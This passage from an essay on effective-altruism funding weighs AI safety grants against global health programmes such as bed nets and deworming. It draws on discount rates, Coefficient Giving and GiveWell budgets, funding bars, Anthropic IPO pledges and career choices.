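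How much value bed nets lose depends on what else might happen. A young child saved from malaria can expect to live about 65 more years. The table assumes that any AI catastrophe comes ten years after the child is saved. Its last row also assumes a 10% chance of the 1,400-year life expectancy that Bostrom thinks superintelligence could make possible.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Chance of an ordinary lifespan | Chance of a 1,400-year lifespan | Expected years gained by saving a child |
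|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 65 |
| 10% | 90% | 0% | 60 |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 21 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 155 |

A 10% risk reduces the benefit by less than a tenth. An 80% risk reduces it by about two-thirds, which is like raising the cost of saving a full life from $5,000 to about $15,500. That is a serious loss, but nets would still be far cheaper than most medical care in rich countries.

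In the last row, saving a child is worth more than it would be in a world without AI, despite an 80% chance that everyone dies. This is because lives saved now may become more valuable if AI lengthens or improves them, as a commenter on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* points out. A child who dies of malaria this year can't benefit from a cure for ageing discovered in 2040. This is a good answer to the claim that AI makes nets worthless, but it doesn't help nets compete with alignment, since preventing a catastrophe would give everyone alive the same chance of a long life.

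Pessimism can also make AI work look useless. Jackson Wagner, replying to ScienceMon's *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025), points out that if civilisation is almost certain to end within a few decades, helping people until then starts to look like a good use of money. Moving money from bed nets to alignment is justified only if the risk is high and can be reduced.

### Should donors wait until things settle?

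The third argument is that donors should save their money and make new plans later, because AI may make today's plans obsolete. It may change what things cost, what governments will allow and which problems are worst. This argument doesn't depend on AI being either very good or very bad.

All three arguments treat the arrival of AI as a single event that everything in the future has to pass through. The Rethink Priorities researchers think it may be many events, spread over years and affecting different places at different times. A study of how to organise clinics in a poor country would be wasted if AI transformed healthcare there next year, but could be very useful if that took 20 years. The researchers recall that in 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something quite unforeseeable, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government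 holding all the major weapons. But conventional armies and ordinary diplomacy still mattered a great deal after the invention of nuclear weapons. One failed prediction is weak evidence about AI, though, and the researchers accept that today's forecasters may be right.

Waiting also has drawbacks, because organisations that stop work lose their staff and knowledge and may not be there when donors come back. The researchers also say that if we have no idea whether AI will help or hinder a plan, the possibilities cancel out and the plan is still our best guess. That seems too quick, because a donor who expects to learn something important next year can have a reason to wait even if she doesn't know what it will be. But whatever she learns about AI next year won't help a two-year-old who gets malaria this year, so the case for waiting is much weaker for bed nets than for a 20-year plan to develop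 a country's exports.

This argument applies at least as strongly to AI safety grants. A donor who funds safety research now has to guess what future systems will look like, which companies will build them and what laws will apply. If transformative AI arrives in three years, a five-year research programme will finish too late. Some safety work may do harm, since people worried about existential risk helped to found and fund companies that have sped up AI development. The possibility that nets will soon be obsolete is not evidence that a particular AI grant will work.

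Conrad suggests a course between waiting and carrying on as before, in which funders choose more projects that would still be useful if AI arrived early and look for the obstacles that would remain after science had sped up. In his own field, this favours work on regulation, because AI may solve the technical problems of growing meat but not the legal ones. He thinks health and climate funders made a serious mistake in 2023 and 2024 by doing too little to prepare for a Donald Trump presidency, which had roughly an even chance of happening. They could have prepared without being sure of the election result, but many were not ready when USAID, the American aid agency, was closed.

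### What if nets lose only half their value?

Critics of the Rethink Priorities essay thought it had picked an easy argument to rebut. One argued that the main reason to prioritise AI is its importance, and that if AI work nearly always outweighs other work, it doesn't matter whether AI also undercuts that other work. The researchers replied that they had deliberately set aside the question of overall value because it was too large for one essay. That is fair, but it means their replies can't show that anyone should fund nets instead of alignment.

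Another critic made the more moderate claim that transformative AI reduces the expected value of other work by 50–90%. If nets now save a life for $5,000, that would be like raising their cost to between $10,000 and $50,000 per life. A loss of this size matters most when the causes are close in cost-effectiveness. If only people alive today count, Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures imply that AI safety costs $12,500 per expected life saved. Nets are ahead on those figures, but would fall behind if they lost more than 60% of their value. If future people count too, AI safety was already thousands of times ahead, so the loss would not change the ranking.

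Clatterbuck agreed that AI could take "chunks" out of the value of many projects, but objected to applying one percentage to all of them. AI can also make a project more valuable. One commenter wanted strong arguments before believing that AI would make a promising project look much better. The researchers answered with the example of making it harder to buy the ingredients for a biological weapon. That does only a little good while few people know how to use them, but much more if an AI can explain how. Such cases may still be unusual, but a donor to global health doesn't need an average across causes, because she can estimate how much value a given programme would lose.

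### Nets and deworming

GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) includes a worked example for Uganda. A grant of $1 million lets about 45,000 more children under five sleep under nets. Campaigns usually return every three years, but GiveWell expects each net to protect people effectively for about two. That makes roughly 89,000 child-years of protection. Malaria and related causes would kill 0.64% of unprotected children each year, and nets prevent 51% of those deaths:

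89,000 × 0.0064 × 0.51 ≈ 290 deaths averted

Further adjustments, mainly for what other funders would have done, bring this down to about 200, or one for every $5,000. If AI ended malaria a year after the nets went up, the nets would already have saved around 100 children. If it took two years, they would have saved all 200 or so.

Deworming is different because its main benefit is that treated children may earn more as adults. GiveWell relies mostly on a trial in Kenya that followed children for about 20 years after treatment, and models the gain over a whole working life. If AI makes everyone rich before those children grow up, the extra earnings will hardly matter to them.

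The next table compares the two kinds of benefit on the harsh assumption that transformative AI ends all further benefit the day it arrives. It also assumes that nets go up a year after the donation and work for two years, that higher earnings begin after ten years and last for 40, and that AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does.

| Even chance of transformative AI within | Share of nets' protection that comes first | Share of extra adult earnings that comes first |
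|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 51% | less than 1% |
| 5 years | 76% | 4% |
| 10 years | 87% | 17% |
| 20 years | 93% | 38% |

Even someone with very short timelines should expect nets to keep at least half of their life-saving effect. But about 32% of their modelled benefit in Uganda comes from higher incomes later in life, and that part is as exposed to short timelines as deworming is. GiveWell already has doubts about this income benefit because the evidence for it is weak.

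GiveWell allows for some of this by counting future earnings for less the later they come. In 2022 its discount rate was 4% a year. According to *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, 1.7 points of that were for rising incomes, 0.9 for benefits such as better nutrition that compound over time, and 1.4 for the chance that something unexpected prevents the benefits. The essay argues that 1.4 is too low to cover transformative AI. If there is an even chance of it within 18 years and the same chance x every year, then:

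(1 − x)¹⁸ = 0.5, so x ≈ 3.8%

Allowing for that would raise the total discount rate to about 7%, which would cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming charities by 45% or 46%. An even chance of transformative AI within five years would imply a discount rate of nearly 13% a year for AI alone.

Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* tentatively recommended keeping the 1.4%, which it found roughly in line with other estimates. One reason not to discount by the full chance that AI arrives is that, as a commenter on the essay noted, AI could take years to affect the poorest countries, where extra income would still be useful in the meantime. The essay's author accepted that this weakened the conclusion, but one participant in the discussion doubted that the delay would be long enough to change the discount rate much.

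The choice of rate affects GiveWell's top charities less. When the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked about it, GiveWell replied that a 10% rate would lower its estimates for all four, because each estimate includes some future earnings, but that it did not expect to change its recommendations. In *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*, a worker at the Against Malaria Foundation says that AGI timelines don't matter to the day-to-day job of distributing nets.

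Tristan Cook builds the same contrast into a model in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*. "Fast" programmes, such as pain relief, do all their good in the first year, while "slow" ones, such as education, keep producing benefits. In one of his examples, the best fast programme does five times as much good as the best slow one in the first year, but only a quarter as much in the long run. If the slow programme's benefit fades by 5% a year, which fits those figures, and AI would end it altogether, the fast programme does more good once the yearly chance of AI exceeds about 16%, or even odds within four years. Cook warns that his full model is sensitive to its inputs and is only for illustration. He also doesn't think funders should drop slow programmes at once, because the best fast ones can absorb only so much money too.

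### Spending a health budget sooner

Coefficient Giving considers the advance of AI one reason to spend its global health money faster, though some people conclude from short timelines that donors should give up on global health. It gave this reason in July 2026, when it raised that year's allocation for GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) argues that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world "massively richer" and reduce the need for health donations. A fixed amount of health money would then do more good before that happens than afterwards.

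AI was only a secondary reason. The main one was that Coefficient Giving expects much more money for global health in the coming years, from Good Ventures and from other donors. It would rather fund the best programmes now than save money for a time when many funders are competing for them.

Both reasons fit into one comparison. For a donor choosing between giving now and investing the money for later:

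lives saved by waiting ÷ lives saved now = chance the money can still save children × growth of the money ÷ growth in the cost of saving a life

The table applies this to a ten-year wait. In the first four cases the money grows by 5% a year.

| Case | Growth of the money | Growth in cost per life | Chance it can still save children | Waiting ÷ giving now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 1.63 times | 1 | 100% | 1.63 |
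| Even chance within 20 years | 1.63 times | 1 | 71% | 1.15 |
| Even chance within 10 years | 1.63 times | 1 | 50% | 0.81 |
| Even chance within 20 years, and other funders use up the cheapest programmes | 1.63 times | 1.6 times | 71% | 0.72 |
| AI boom that may leave the poor behind | 5 times | 1 | 30% | 1.50 |

A figure below 1 means the donor should give now. Short timelines alone produce that result in the third row, but the fourth row requires both of Coefficient Giving's reasons. The chance of extinction also favours giving now, because money saved until then would never be spent.

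ScienceMon, a biologist who has pledged to give to charity but doesn't feel able to contribute to AI safety, concluded that the prospect of superintelligence favours generous personal donations to global health now. On this view, there will be nobody left to help in 2040 if superintelligence goes badly, and nobody will need much help if it goes well.

The last row of the table shows how this argument could fail. Caleb Maresca, replying to ScienceMon, described a middle outcome in which AI replaces most human labour and investments soar, while billions of people have neither jobs nor savings. A donor who had kept her money could then help far more people than she can today. Coefficient Giving allows for a similar outcome in its call for proposals. Cook thinks it more likely that money won't be useful after superintelligence, because he expects human extinction or disempowerment. He suspects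 that even the good outcomes would look nothing like today's economy. Wagner thinks donors who hold money back for Maresca's scenario are betting too much on one specific future. The argument for spending sooner therefore holds only if the gains from AI reach poor countries or money loses its usefulness in some other way.

The argument also assumes that the health budget is fixed. If a funder can move the money to alignment, short timelines may be a stronger reason to do that than to buy nets sooner. Wagner identified this gap when he wrote that a large funder who became convinced that AGI was close, and responded by spending heavily on quick improvements in welfare, would seem almost like a parody. He later explained that he meant very large donors, and that he admired individuals who gave to effective health charities. Under worldview diversification, a health team can't move its money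 to alignment, so it only has to decide when to spend its share.

Funders can spend sooner and still spread the money over several years. Suppose a health team has $100 million for the next ten years, returns are logarithmic and savings earn no interest. Without AI, the best plan is to spend $10 million a year. With an even chance that AI ends the need within five years, the best plan is to spend about $17 million in the first year, falling to about $5 million in the tenth. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand into new regions, which is one reason Coefficient Giving wants them to start growing now.

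Two of Coefficient Giving's leaders, Alexander Berger and Otis Reid, have different AI timelines, and the organisation calls the implications for its health work "more nuanced" than for its AI work. The two can still agree that spending should speed up, because any increase in the chance of an early, safe transition favours spending somewhat sooner. Their disagreement matters more for how much to speed up. In the example, a 50% chance of the transition within 20 years instead of five would lower the first year's spending from $17 million to less than $12 million.

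The decision could still turn out badly if the expected wave of donations doesn't come and AI takes longer than expected, because there would be less money left to protect children in the 2030s. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) says the donations depend on the price of some extremely volatile assets and on how much of that wealth the owners give to global health. Coefficient Giving thinks the total is as likely to be much larger than it expects as to be low or zero.

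## Has AI safety funding taken money from global health?

Coefficient Giving's budget is the best place to look for an answer, since the grantmaker funds both causes on a large scale and gets most of its money from one source, Good Ventures. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. If AI safety has taken money from global health, the effect should be visible in that budget.

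### The totals side by side

| Coefficient Giving's funding | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168m | $351m | on track for over $1bn |
| Technical AI safety team alone | $46m | $157m | – |
| Biosecurity | $30m | $65m | over $150m so far |
| GiveWell's recommendations | about $100m | about $100m | $1bn, raised from $175m |

The broad AI figures and the biosecurity figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and the narrower AI figures come from its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The GiveWell entries for 2024 and 2025 are a yearly average because in October 2023 Coefficient Giving promised $300 million over three years (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026*, 2025).

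Neither cause has lost money by this measure. AI safety will get about six times as much in 2026 as in 2024, and GiveWell's recommendations will get about ten times as much. GiveWell's share of the combined total fell from 37% in 2024 to 22% in 2025, when AI safety gained $183 million and GiveWell gained nothing, before rising to about half in 2026. Someone who looked only at 2025 might have concluded that AI safety was taking money from GiveWell. The recovery may not last, because Coefficient Giving calls the GiveWell money "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". If GiveWell's allocation went back to $175 million in 2027 and AI safety stayed at $1 billion, GiveWell's share would drop to 15%.

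The rows also measure different things. The AI row counts commitments, including multi-year grants such as more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. "Fieldbuilding" means recruiting and training people for the field. The GiveWell row shows an allocation, which is money set aside for grants that GiveWell will recommend. In December 2025, when the allocation was $175 million, Coefficient Giving already doubted that GiveWell could spend all of its funding in 2026.

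*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) puts GiveWell's total grants, from all its donors, at $418 million in 2025 and over $400 million by mid-2026. If this year's grants total $1 billion and other donors supply $300 million, GiveWell will use only $700 million of Coefficient Giving's allocation. But the GiveWell row leaves out Coefficient Giving's other global health spending, including work on lead poisoning, new vaccines and government aid policy. The table is therefore good evidence of the direction of each cause's funding, but not of their exact ratio.

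### Why growth in both causes doesn't settle the question

AI safety can take money from global health even when funding for both grows. Suppose a foundation's budget grows from $100 million to $300 million while AI safety's share rises from 20% to 50%, with the rest going to global health. Health funding rises from $80 million to $150 million, but that is $90 million less than the $240 million it would have received if its share had stayed the same.

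Something like this may have happened in 2024. Coefficient Giving reports that GiveWell raised $307 million from other donors that year, compared with a median projection of $421 million. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety the same year, more than enough to fill the $114 million gap. At $5,000 to $8,000 per life saved, filling it would have saved roughly 14,000 to 23,000 people, mostly young children. Conversely, the $825 million that Coefficient Giving added to GiveWell's allocation in July 2026 would have paid for AI safety at the 2025 level for more than two years.

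These sums show what the money could have done, not necessarily what would have happened to it. Good Ventures has a fortune to spend over many years, and money it doesn't grant this year stays invested. If Coefficient Giving had turned down an AI safety grant in 2024, the money might have bought nets that year or in 2026, or funded a different AI grant in 2027. Each dollar can be spent only once, so there is still a trade-off over the life of the fortune, but nobody can say which grant a particular dollar displaced.

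Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says in his letter that the organisation still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". He also says that because almost every fund is getting a bigger budget in 2026, his staff should worry less about moving dollars at the margin and more about creating organisations worth funding.

The budget does seem to have grown enough to pay for the GiveWell surge without taking money from AI safety. In December, Coefficient Giving planned for GiveWell's $175 million to be a little over 10% of its 2026 giving, which implies a total of about $1.6 billion. GiveWell's recommendations and AI safety alone now come to over $2 billion. The surge may have displaced other giving, but AI safety funding still grew faster than planned. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, since he cared more about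 growth in later years. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025.

AI safety may be limited more by a shortage of people than by money. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its AI and biosecurity team, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. GiveWell's grants take up hardly any of its staff's time, because GiveWell does the research and many of the programmes deliver something simple to many people. Cancelling the surge would therefore have freed a lot of money for AI safety but few of the people needed to spend it well.

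The largest grants show the same contrast. Coefficient Giving (2026) describes its $212 million share of the $276 million Congo bed net grant as part of its largest grant ever. Without the grant, 10 of the country's 26 provinces would have entered the 2027–29 net campaigns with no funding. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The bed net grant funds a charity with long practice in distributing nets, while Resolution has to use its grant to hire people and work out what they should study.

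### What the funding bars show

A funding bar can be better evidence of a shortage than total funding, because the bar rises when funders have to turn away programmes they would once have paid for. Coefficient Giving's bar for global health was about 1,000x in 2022–23. It had risen to about 2,100x by the organisation's October 2023 allocation to GiveWell and was still about 2,000x in December 2025. It fell back to about 1,000x in July 2026.

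At 1,000x, each dollar has to do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For a health programme, that means saving a year of healthy life for $100, or for $50 at 2,000x. For nearly three years, Coefficient Giving was turning down health programmes that cost, say, $80 per healthy year, which it would now fund.

Coefficient Giving gives three reasons for the rise in its bar in 2023: its assets had fallen, it had found better opportunities, and it had shifted allocations within its portfolio. The third could include money moving from health to AI safety, so it is the closest thing to direct evidence that one cause lost funding to another, but the explanation doesn't show how much each reason contributed to the rise. Good Ventures' available assets have since grown by roughly 50%. That growth and expected future money have brought the bar back down, even as AI spending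 has risen sharply.

GiveWell's bar looks much lower because it is measured against giving cash to very poor people, to whom a dollar matters far more than to someone earning $50,000. GiveWell lowered the bar from 8x to 6x earlier in 2026, and estimates that this may lead to about $90 million in grants this year that it might not otherwise have made.

A funder working within global health can try to close the gap between the two bars. By Coefficient Giving's conversion, 9x in GiveWell's units is about 2,000x in its own, so its new bar of 1,000x is about 4.5x in GiveWell's units. GiveWell's bar of 6x is about 1,330x in Coefficient Giving's units, a third higher than Coefficient Giving's bar. While that gap lasts, moving money from Coefficient Giving's weakest health grants to GiveWell's should do more good. Coefficient Giving plans to watch the gap and, if GiveWell doesn't lower its bar further,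 either raise its own or give GiveWell more.

Even this conversion needs a lot of judgement. In 2025 GiveWell and Coefficient Giving scored a sample of each other's grants. They nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving rated its own grants about three times as highly as GiveWell did. Many of those grants fund research or policy campaigns that will probably fail but could achieve a great deal, and GiveWell is more sceptical of such grants. Coefficient Giving gave both views equal weight, and also revised its estimate of how much of the benefit from GiveWell's recommendations comes from better health. These changes, which involved no new facts about malaria, raised its estimate of the recommendations' value by 44%.

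No similar exercise has linked either bar to AI safety. Both bars are measured in extra income and healthy years, whereas an AI safety grant is meant to lower the probability of a catastrophe. A rough conversion is possible if we count only people alive today. At the new bar, $1 billion buys 10 million years of healthy life. If 8 billion people have an average of 40 years left, as Bostrom assumes, the same sum spent on AI safety would match that by cutting the chance of everyone's death by 1 in 32,000. At the old bar, the cut would have needed to be 1 in 16,000. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of 1 in 100,000 is too small to meet either bar, but easily exceeds both if future people count.

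The halving of the health bar means that the last health dollar does about half as much good as before. This strengthens the case for AI safety at the margin unless the last AI safety dollar has lost at least as much value. It doesn't mean that health and AI safety grants now do equal good at the margin, because Coefficient Giving aims to equalise returns within a cause and only sometimes between causes. It divides money between worldviews partly because it doubts that value can be compared across them on a single scale.

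### Donors who wanted the GiveWell money spent elsewhere

Some effective altruists thought the surge was a mistake. One argued that, under a wide range of beliefs, a donation to AI safety, biosecurity or the defence of American democracy would do much more good over ten years than one to global health. Others replied that Moskovitz's fortune had grown so much that GiveWell's billion might take little from those causes, and the first critic became much less opposed.

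That reply addresses the worry that AI safety would have to cut its budget, but not the original claim, because even a rich foundation could spend its billion on something else. If AI safety grants do ten times as much good per dollar, a funder with spare money should make more of them before buying more bed nets. The better answer is that AI safety has too few people and projects to fund. A funder can believe that the best AI safety grants are worth far more than nets and still find that the next $825 million would go to weak grants. The remaining option is to save the money until better grants appear, which Coefficient Giving has decided against because it expects so much other money to arrive.

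Other critics would have kept the money in global health but given less of it to GiveWell. They suggested funding other charity evaluators, research on family planning, and work on economic growth. One critic, who disclosed involvement with another global health fund, advised donors with millions to help build organisations that could absorb future money. This critic thought little had changed for people giving thousands, because a programme at GiveWell's new bar was still an excellent use of a small donation. The critic also worried that effective altruism's two largest health grantmakers now depend on the same volatile fortune.

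Coefficient Giving shares part of this concern. It wants the field to depend less on any single funder, including itself. In September, it offered between $200,000 and more than $50 million each to people starting or expanding specialised health funds.

Other donors may also leave. Coefficient Giving admits that GiveWell's marginal dollar now does less good than it did, and calls it "perfectly rational" for some funders to give elsewhere in response. If a third of the $307 million that GiveWell raised from others in 2024 went to other causes, global health would lose about $100 million of the $825 million it had gained. Health funding would then have displaced other health funding, and some of the displaced money might have gone to AI safety.

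### Money that has been promised

Both surges depend partly on wealth that nobody has donated yet. Much of it is in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Former OpenAI researchers founded the company in 2021 because they feared that OpenAI would not develop AI safely. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale at $83 each that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, as Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports.

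Anthropic's share price has varied widely since the IPO. It closed at $97.17 on the first day. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a record of $122.18 on 3 December. UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start* gives the 3 December close as $121.04.

Valuations of the whole company are less reliable than the share price. On 3 December, CNA put the company's value at roughly $1.63 trillion, while ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put it at nearly $2.2 trillion. Both gave almost the same price per share, so they must have used different share counts. Magyar Nemzet's *Minden korábbi rekordot megdöntött az Anthropic tőzsdei bevezetése* (2026) notes that the $1.5 trillion valuation at the listing included employees' options and the like. The same method gives the higher December figure. Multiplying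 the number of pledged shares by the share price is a safer way to estimate donations.

| Pledge | Shares | Value at $83 | Value at $121.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the seven founders' stakes | 1.35bn | $112bn | $164bn |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 0.85bn | $71bn | $103bn |
| Company match for staff donations | 0.55bn | $46bn | $67bn |
| Staff pledges | about 0.24bn | $20bn | $29bn |
| Total | about 3bn | $249bn | $362bn |

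*Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) gives the value of the founders' holdings, which were worth less at the last private price. The numbers for the fund, the match and the staff come from a TechCrunch estimate that UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* summarises. The staff figure is the least certain, because TechCrunch had to guess how much staff had pledged.

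Almost none of this has been paid to charities. According to Anthropic's filing, the founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable, and the timing and recipients are undecided. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the founders sold just over 23 million shares in the listing. The sale would have brought in about $1.9 billion before tax, less than 2% of what they have pledged, and they might not donate it.

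Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to an Associated Press report on KSL. Anthropic will match donated shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones, so the lock-up delays the matching shares too. Some shares will go into donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants at any later date, so a donation may not reach a working charity for years.

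The Public Benefit Fund is different again, because Anthropic owns it. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholders' approval, and lets the board add 2% each time the company's value grows by half. The board could next add shares at $124.50 a share, about 3% above the closing price on 3 December. Anthropic mentions large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people, and its main example is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

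The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could be as important. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation held about 26% of the company and announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. One donor would thus fund both health and protection against AI, although most of the health money could go to medical research for rich countries. OpenAI is still private, but *Anthropic blows past $2tn in Nasdaq debut, tops SpaceX's June listing* (2026) reports that it is considering a 2027 listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts OpenAI's latest, reduced target for a private valuation at $1.25 trillion. A 26% stake would be worth $325 billion at that valuation, though new investors will have diluted the foundation's share.

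### How much might reach global health?

Coefficient Giving breaks its forecast of future health money into three uncertain quantities:

money for global health = value of the assets × share given to charity soon × share of that going to global health

The next table applies this to the Anthropic pledges. The asset values follow from the share price, while the percentages are only illustrations.

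| Value of pledged shares | Given in a year | Going to global health | Global health gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $220bn (low of 25 November) | 1% | 5% | $110m |
| $250bn (listing price) | 4% | 10% | $1bn |
| $360bn (close on 3 December) | 8% | 20% | $5.8bn |

None of these cases is extreme, but the highest is more than 50 times the lowest. The share price accounts for little of that difference, so a donor who could predict the share price would still not know how much to expect.

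The split between causes is especially hard to predict. According to UA.News, TechCrunch's interviews with staff and institutions suggest that the money will probably go to groups linked to effective altruism and to AI safety research. Only the money for effective altruism groups would benefit global health. Other donors may choose neither cause. The US Treasury Secretary has said that at least one Anthropic founder will soon donate to a savings programme for American children. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has justified his own pledge by citing the danger of extreme inequality, a concern that could lead him to fund either malaria programmes or support for unemployed programmers.

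A large part of AI safety's future funding would therefore come from people whom AI has made rich. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Such donors may know the technology well and take its dangers seriously. But if a research group concluded that AI companies should stop building larger models for five years, a law requiring this could wipe out much of the fortune that paid for the research. Knowing this could influence researchers who expect to ask for more money, even if the donor never interferes.

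Global health would have a milder version of the same problem. Malaria charities don't have to criticise AI companies to do their job, but their budgets could rise and fall with those companies' share prices. Between the low of 25 November and the close on 3 December, the founders' pledge gained about $64 billion in value, more than 60 times what GiveWell expects to grant in 2026. A crash could cut funding for bed nets more than any decision to favour AI safety. But the AI boom has already helped to pay for health programmes, because Coefficient Giving increased the GiveWell allocation in expectation of this money. That increase is a result of AI companies' success rather than of AI safety grants.

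### What happens to the cost of saving a life

The Economist has reported that the marginal cost of saving a child could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 as new money uses up the cheapest opportunities. This seems plausible based on GiveWell's figures. GiveWell puts the Congo grant at 16x and about $4,100 per death averted. A grant with the same mix of benefits that only just met GiveWell's old bar of 8x would cost about $8,200 per death averted. At the current bar of 6x, it would cost about $11,000, and at 4.5x, the equivalent of Coefficient Giving's bar, about $14,600.

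The forecast is thus roughly equivalent to GiveWell's bar falling to Coefficient Giving's current level. The forecast applies to the last grants a funder makes, so the nets in the Congo would still save lives at the old cost. Coefficient Giving expects that more money for GiveWell will save "tens of thousands" of children. The extra $825 million would save 165,000 at $5,000 a life, but 75,000 at $11,000, which fits "tens of thousands" better.

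A price of $15,000 would also change the comparison with AI safety, which costs $12,500 per expected life saved among people alive today on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures. At that cost, AI safety is less cost-effective than nets at $5,000 but would be slightly more cost-effective than a health programme at $15,000. This assumes that AI safety's returns don't fall, but its funding is growing just as fast. If returns are logarithmic and $12,500 was the right figure for 2024, spending six times as much would raise the cost to $75,000. The ranking would then depend on which cause runs out of good projects first.

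### Cuts in government aid

Global health lost a great deal of money in this period, mainly because governments cut their aid. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, estimated in 2025 that international aid for health would fall from about $50 billion in 2024 to $39 billion in 2025. American cuts accounted for most of the drop.

GiveWell can replace only a small part of the lost aid. About $50 million of its grants in the first half of 2026 went directly to urgent needs created by the cuts, including family planning, HIV treatment and malaria prevention, and it says the cuts affect many of its other programmes in some way. In its announcement, Coefficient Giving explained its larger GiveWell allocation chiefly by the expected wave of donations. It did not list replacing lost aid as a reason, though some people assumed it was one.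 But aid cuts do leave more cheap ways of saving lives unfunded, and Berger's letter lists the cuts among the reasons he sees more good opportunities.

Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments for 2024, 2025 and 2026 come to about $1.5 billion. Even if all of it would otherwise have gone to global health, the loss over three years would be only about a seventh of the fall in health aid in 2025 alone. An average dollar of government aid may save fewer lives than a dollar that GiveWell directs, so the gap in lives could be smaller than the gap in money. To close the gap, GiveWell's dollars would have to save about seven times as many lives per dollar as the aid that governments withdrew.

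## Do careers, personal giving and public attention trade off?

Grant totals show where a foundation's money went, but not what career a student would have chosen if she had never heard of AI safety, or whether a family that gives to one appeal ignores the next. Economists have studied how donors respond to new appeals, and political scientists have run experiments on attention. Most of the evidence on careers is what people inside the movement say they have seen.

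### Two people, two jobs

A foundation can move 5% of its budget to another cause in an afternoon, but a doctor who spends 5% of her week on machine learning will probably achieve nothing there, because research takes years to learn and most research jobs are full-time. It also matters who does the work, since some people get far more done than others in an hour of the same job, whereas a hundred dollars buys the same number of nets whoever gives it.

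Economists use the idea of comparative advantage to work out who should do what. A person has a comparative advantage in a job if she gives up less by doing it than other people would. Suppose Maya has run vaccination campaigns, and Leo is an engineer who has also worked in public health. By each cause's own measure, Maya could do eight units of good a year in global health or two in AI safety, while Leo could do nine in either.

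| Arrangement | Health | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Leo in health, Maya in safety | 9 | 2 |
| Maya in health, Leo in safety | 8 | 9 |
| Each divides the year equally | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Both in safety | 0 | 11 |

Leo would be slightly better than Maya at health work, but he should probably leave it to her. If she works in health and he works in safety, rather than the reverse, health loses one unit and safety gains seven.

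Moving Maya into safety as well would give up eight units of health for two of safety, which makes sense only if a unit of safety is worth more than four of health. Someone who values a unit of safety at two units of health should want her to stay where she is, while someone who values it at thousands, as Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply when future people count, should want her to retrain. Comparative advantage is therefore a good reason for some people to work in global health if the causes are fairly close in value, but a weak one if they are far apart.

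The scores also hold only if nobody else would do the work. If a safety organisation would otherwise have hired someone who did eight units, Leo adds only one by taking the job, plus whatever the other applicant achieves elsewhere.

A person can also work for one cause and give to the other, as Kathleen might in Lloyd's example. MacAskill says in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that some employers offer new technical safety researchers about $1 million a year, including shares. A researcher who gave a tenth of that to bed nets would save about 20 children a year, at $5,000 each. Such high pay also suggests that AI safety doesn't draw these people mainly from global health, since many of them would otherwise have worked for technology companies.

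### What 80,000 Hours gave up

The clearest case of a trade-off over careers comes from 80,000 Hours, which had for years helped people compare careers across many causes. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that the organisation would put its "proactive effort" into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It gave three reasons: companies may plausibly develop AGI within a decade, the risks are significant, and few people are working to reduce them. The version for the Effective Altruism Forum gave the date as 2030. For 2025, 80,000 Hours planned to study how to improve the odds of a good outcome, explain how people could contribute, and connect them with jobs in the field.

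It kept its existing articles online, including those on global health, but might no longer promote them. It planned to make roughly 80% of its new podcasts and other content about AGI. A reader who wants to work on malaria can still find the old advice, but that advice will slowly go out of date. Someone who doesn't already know about the cause is less likely to come across it.

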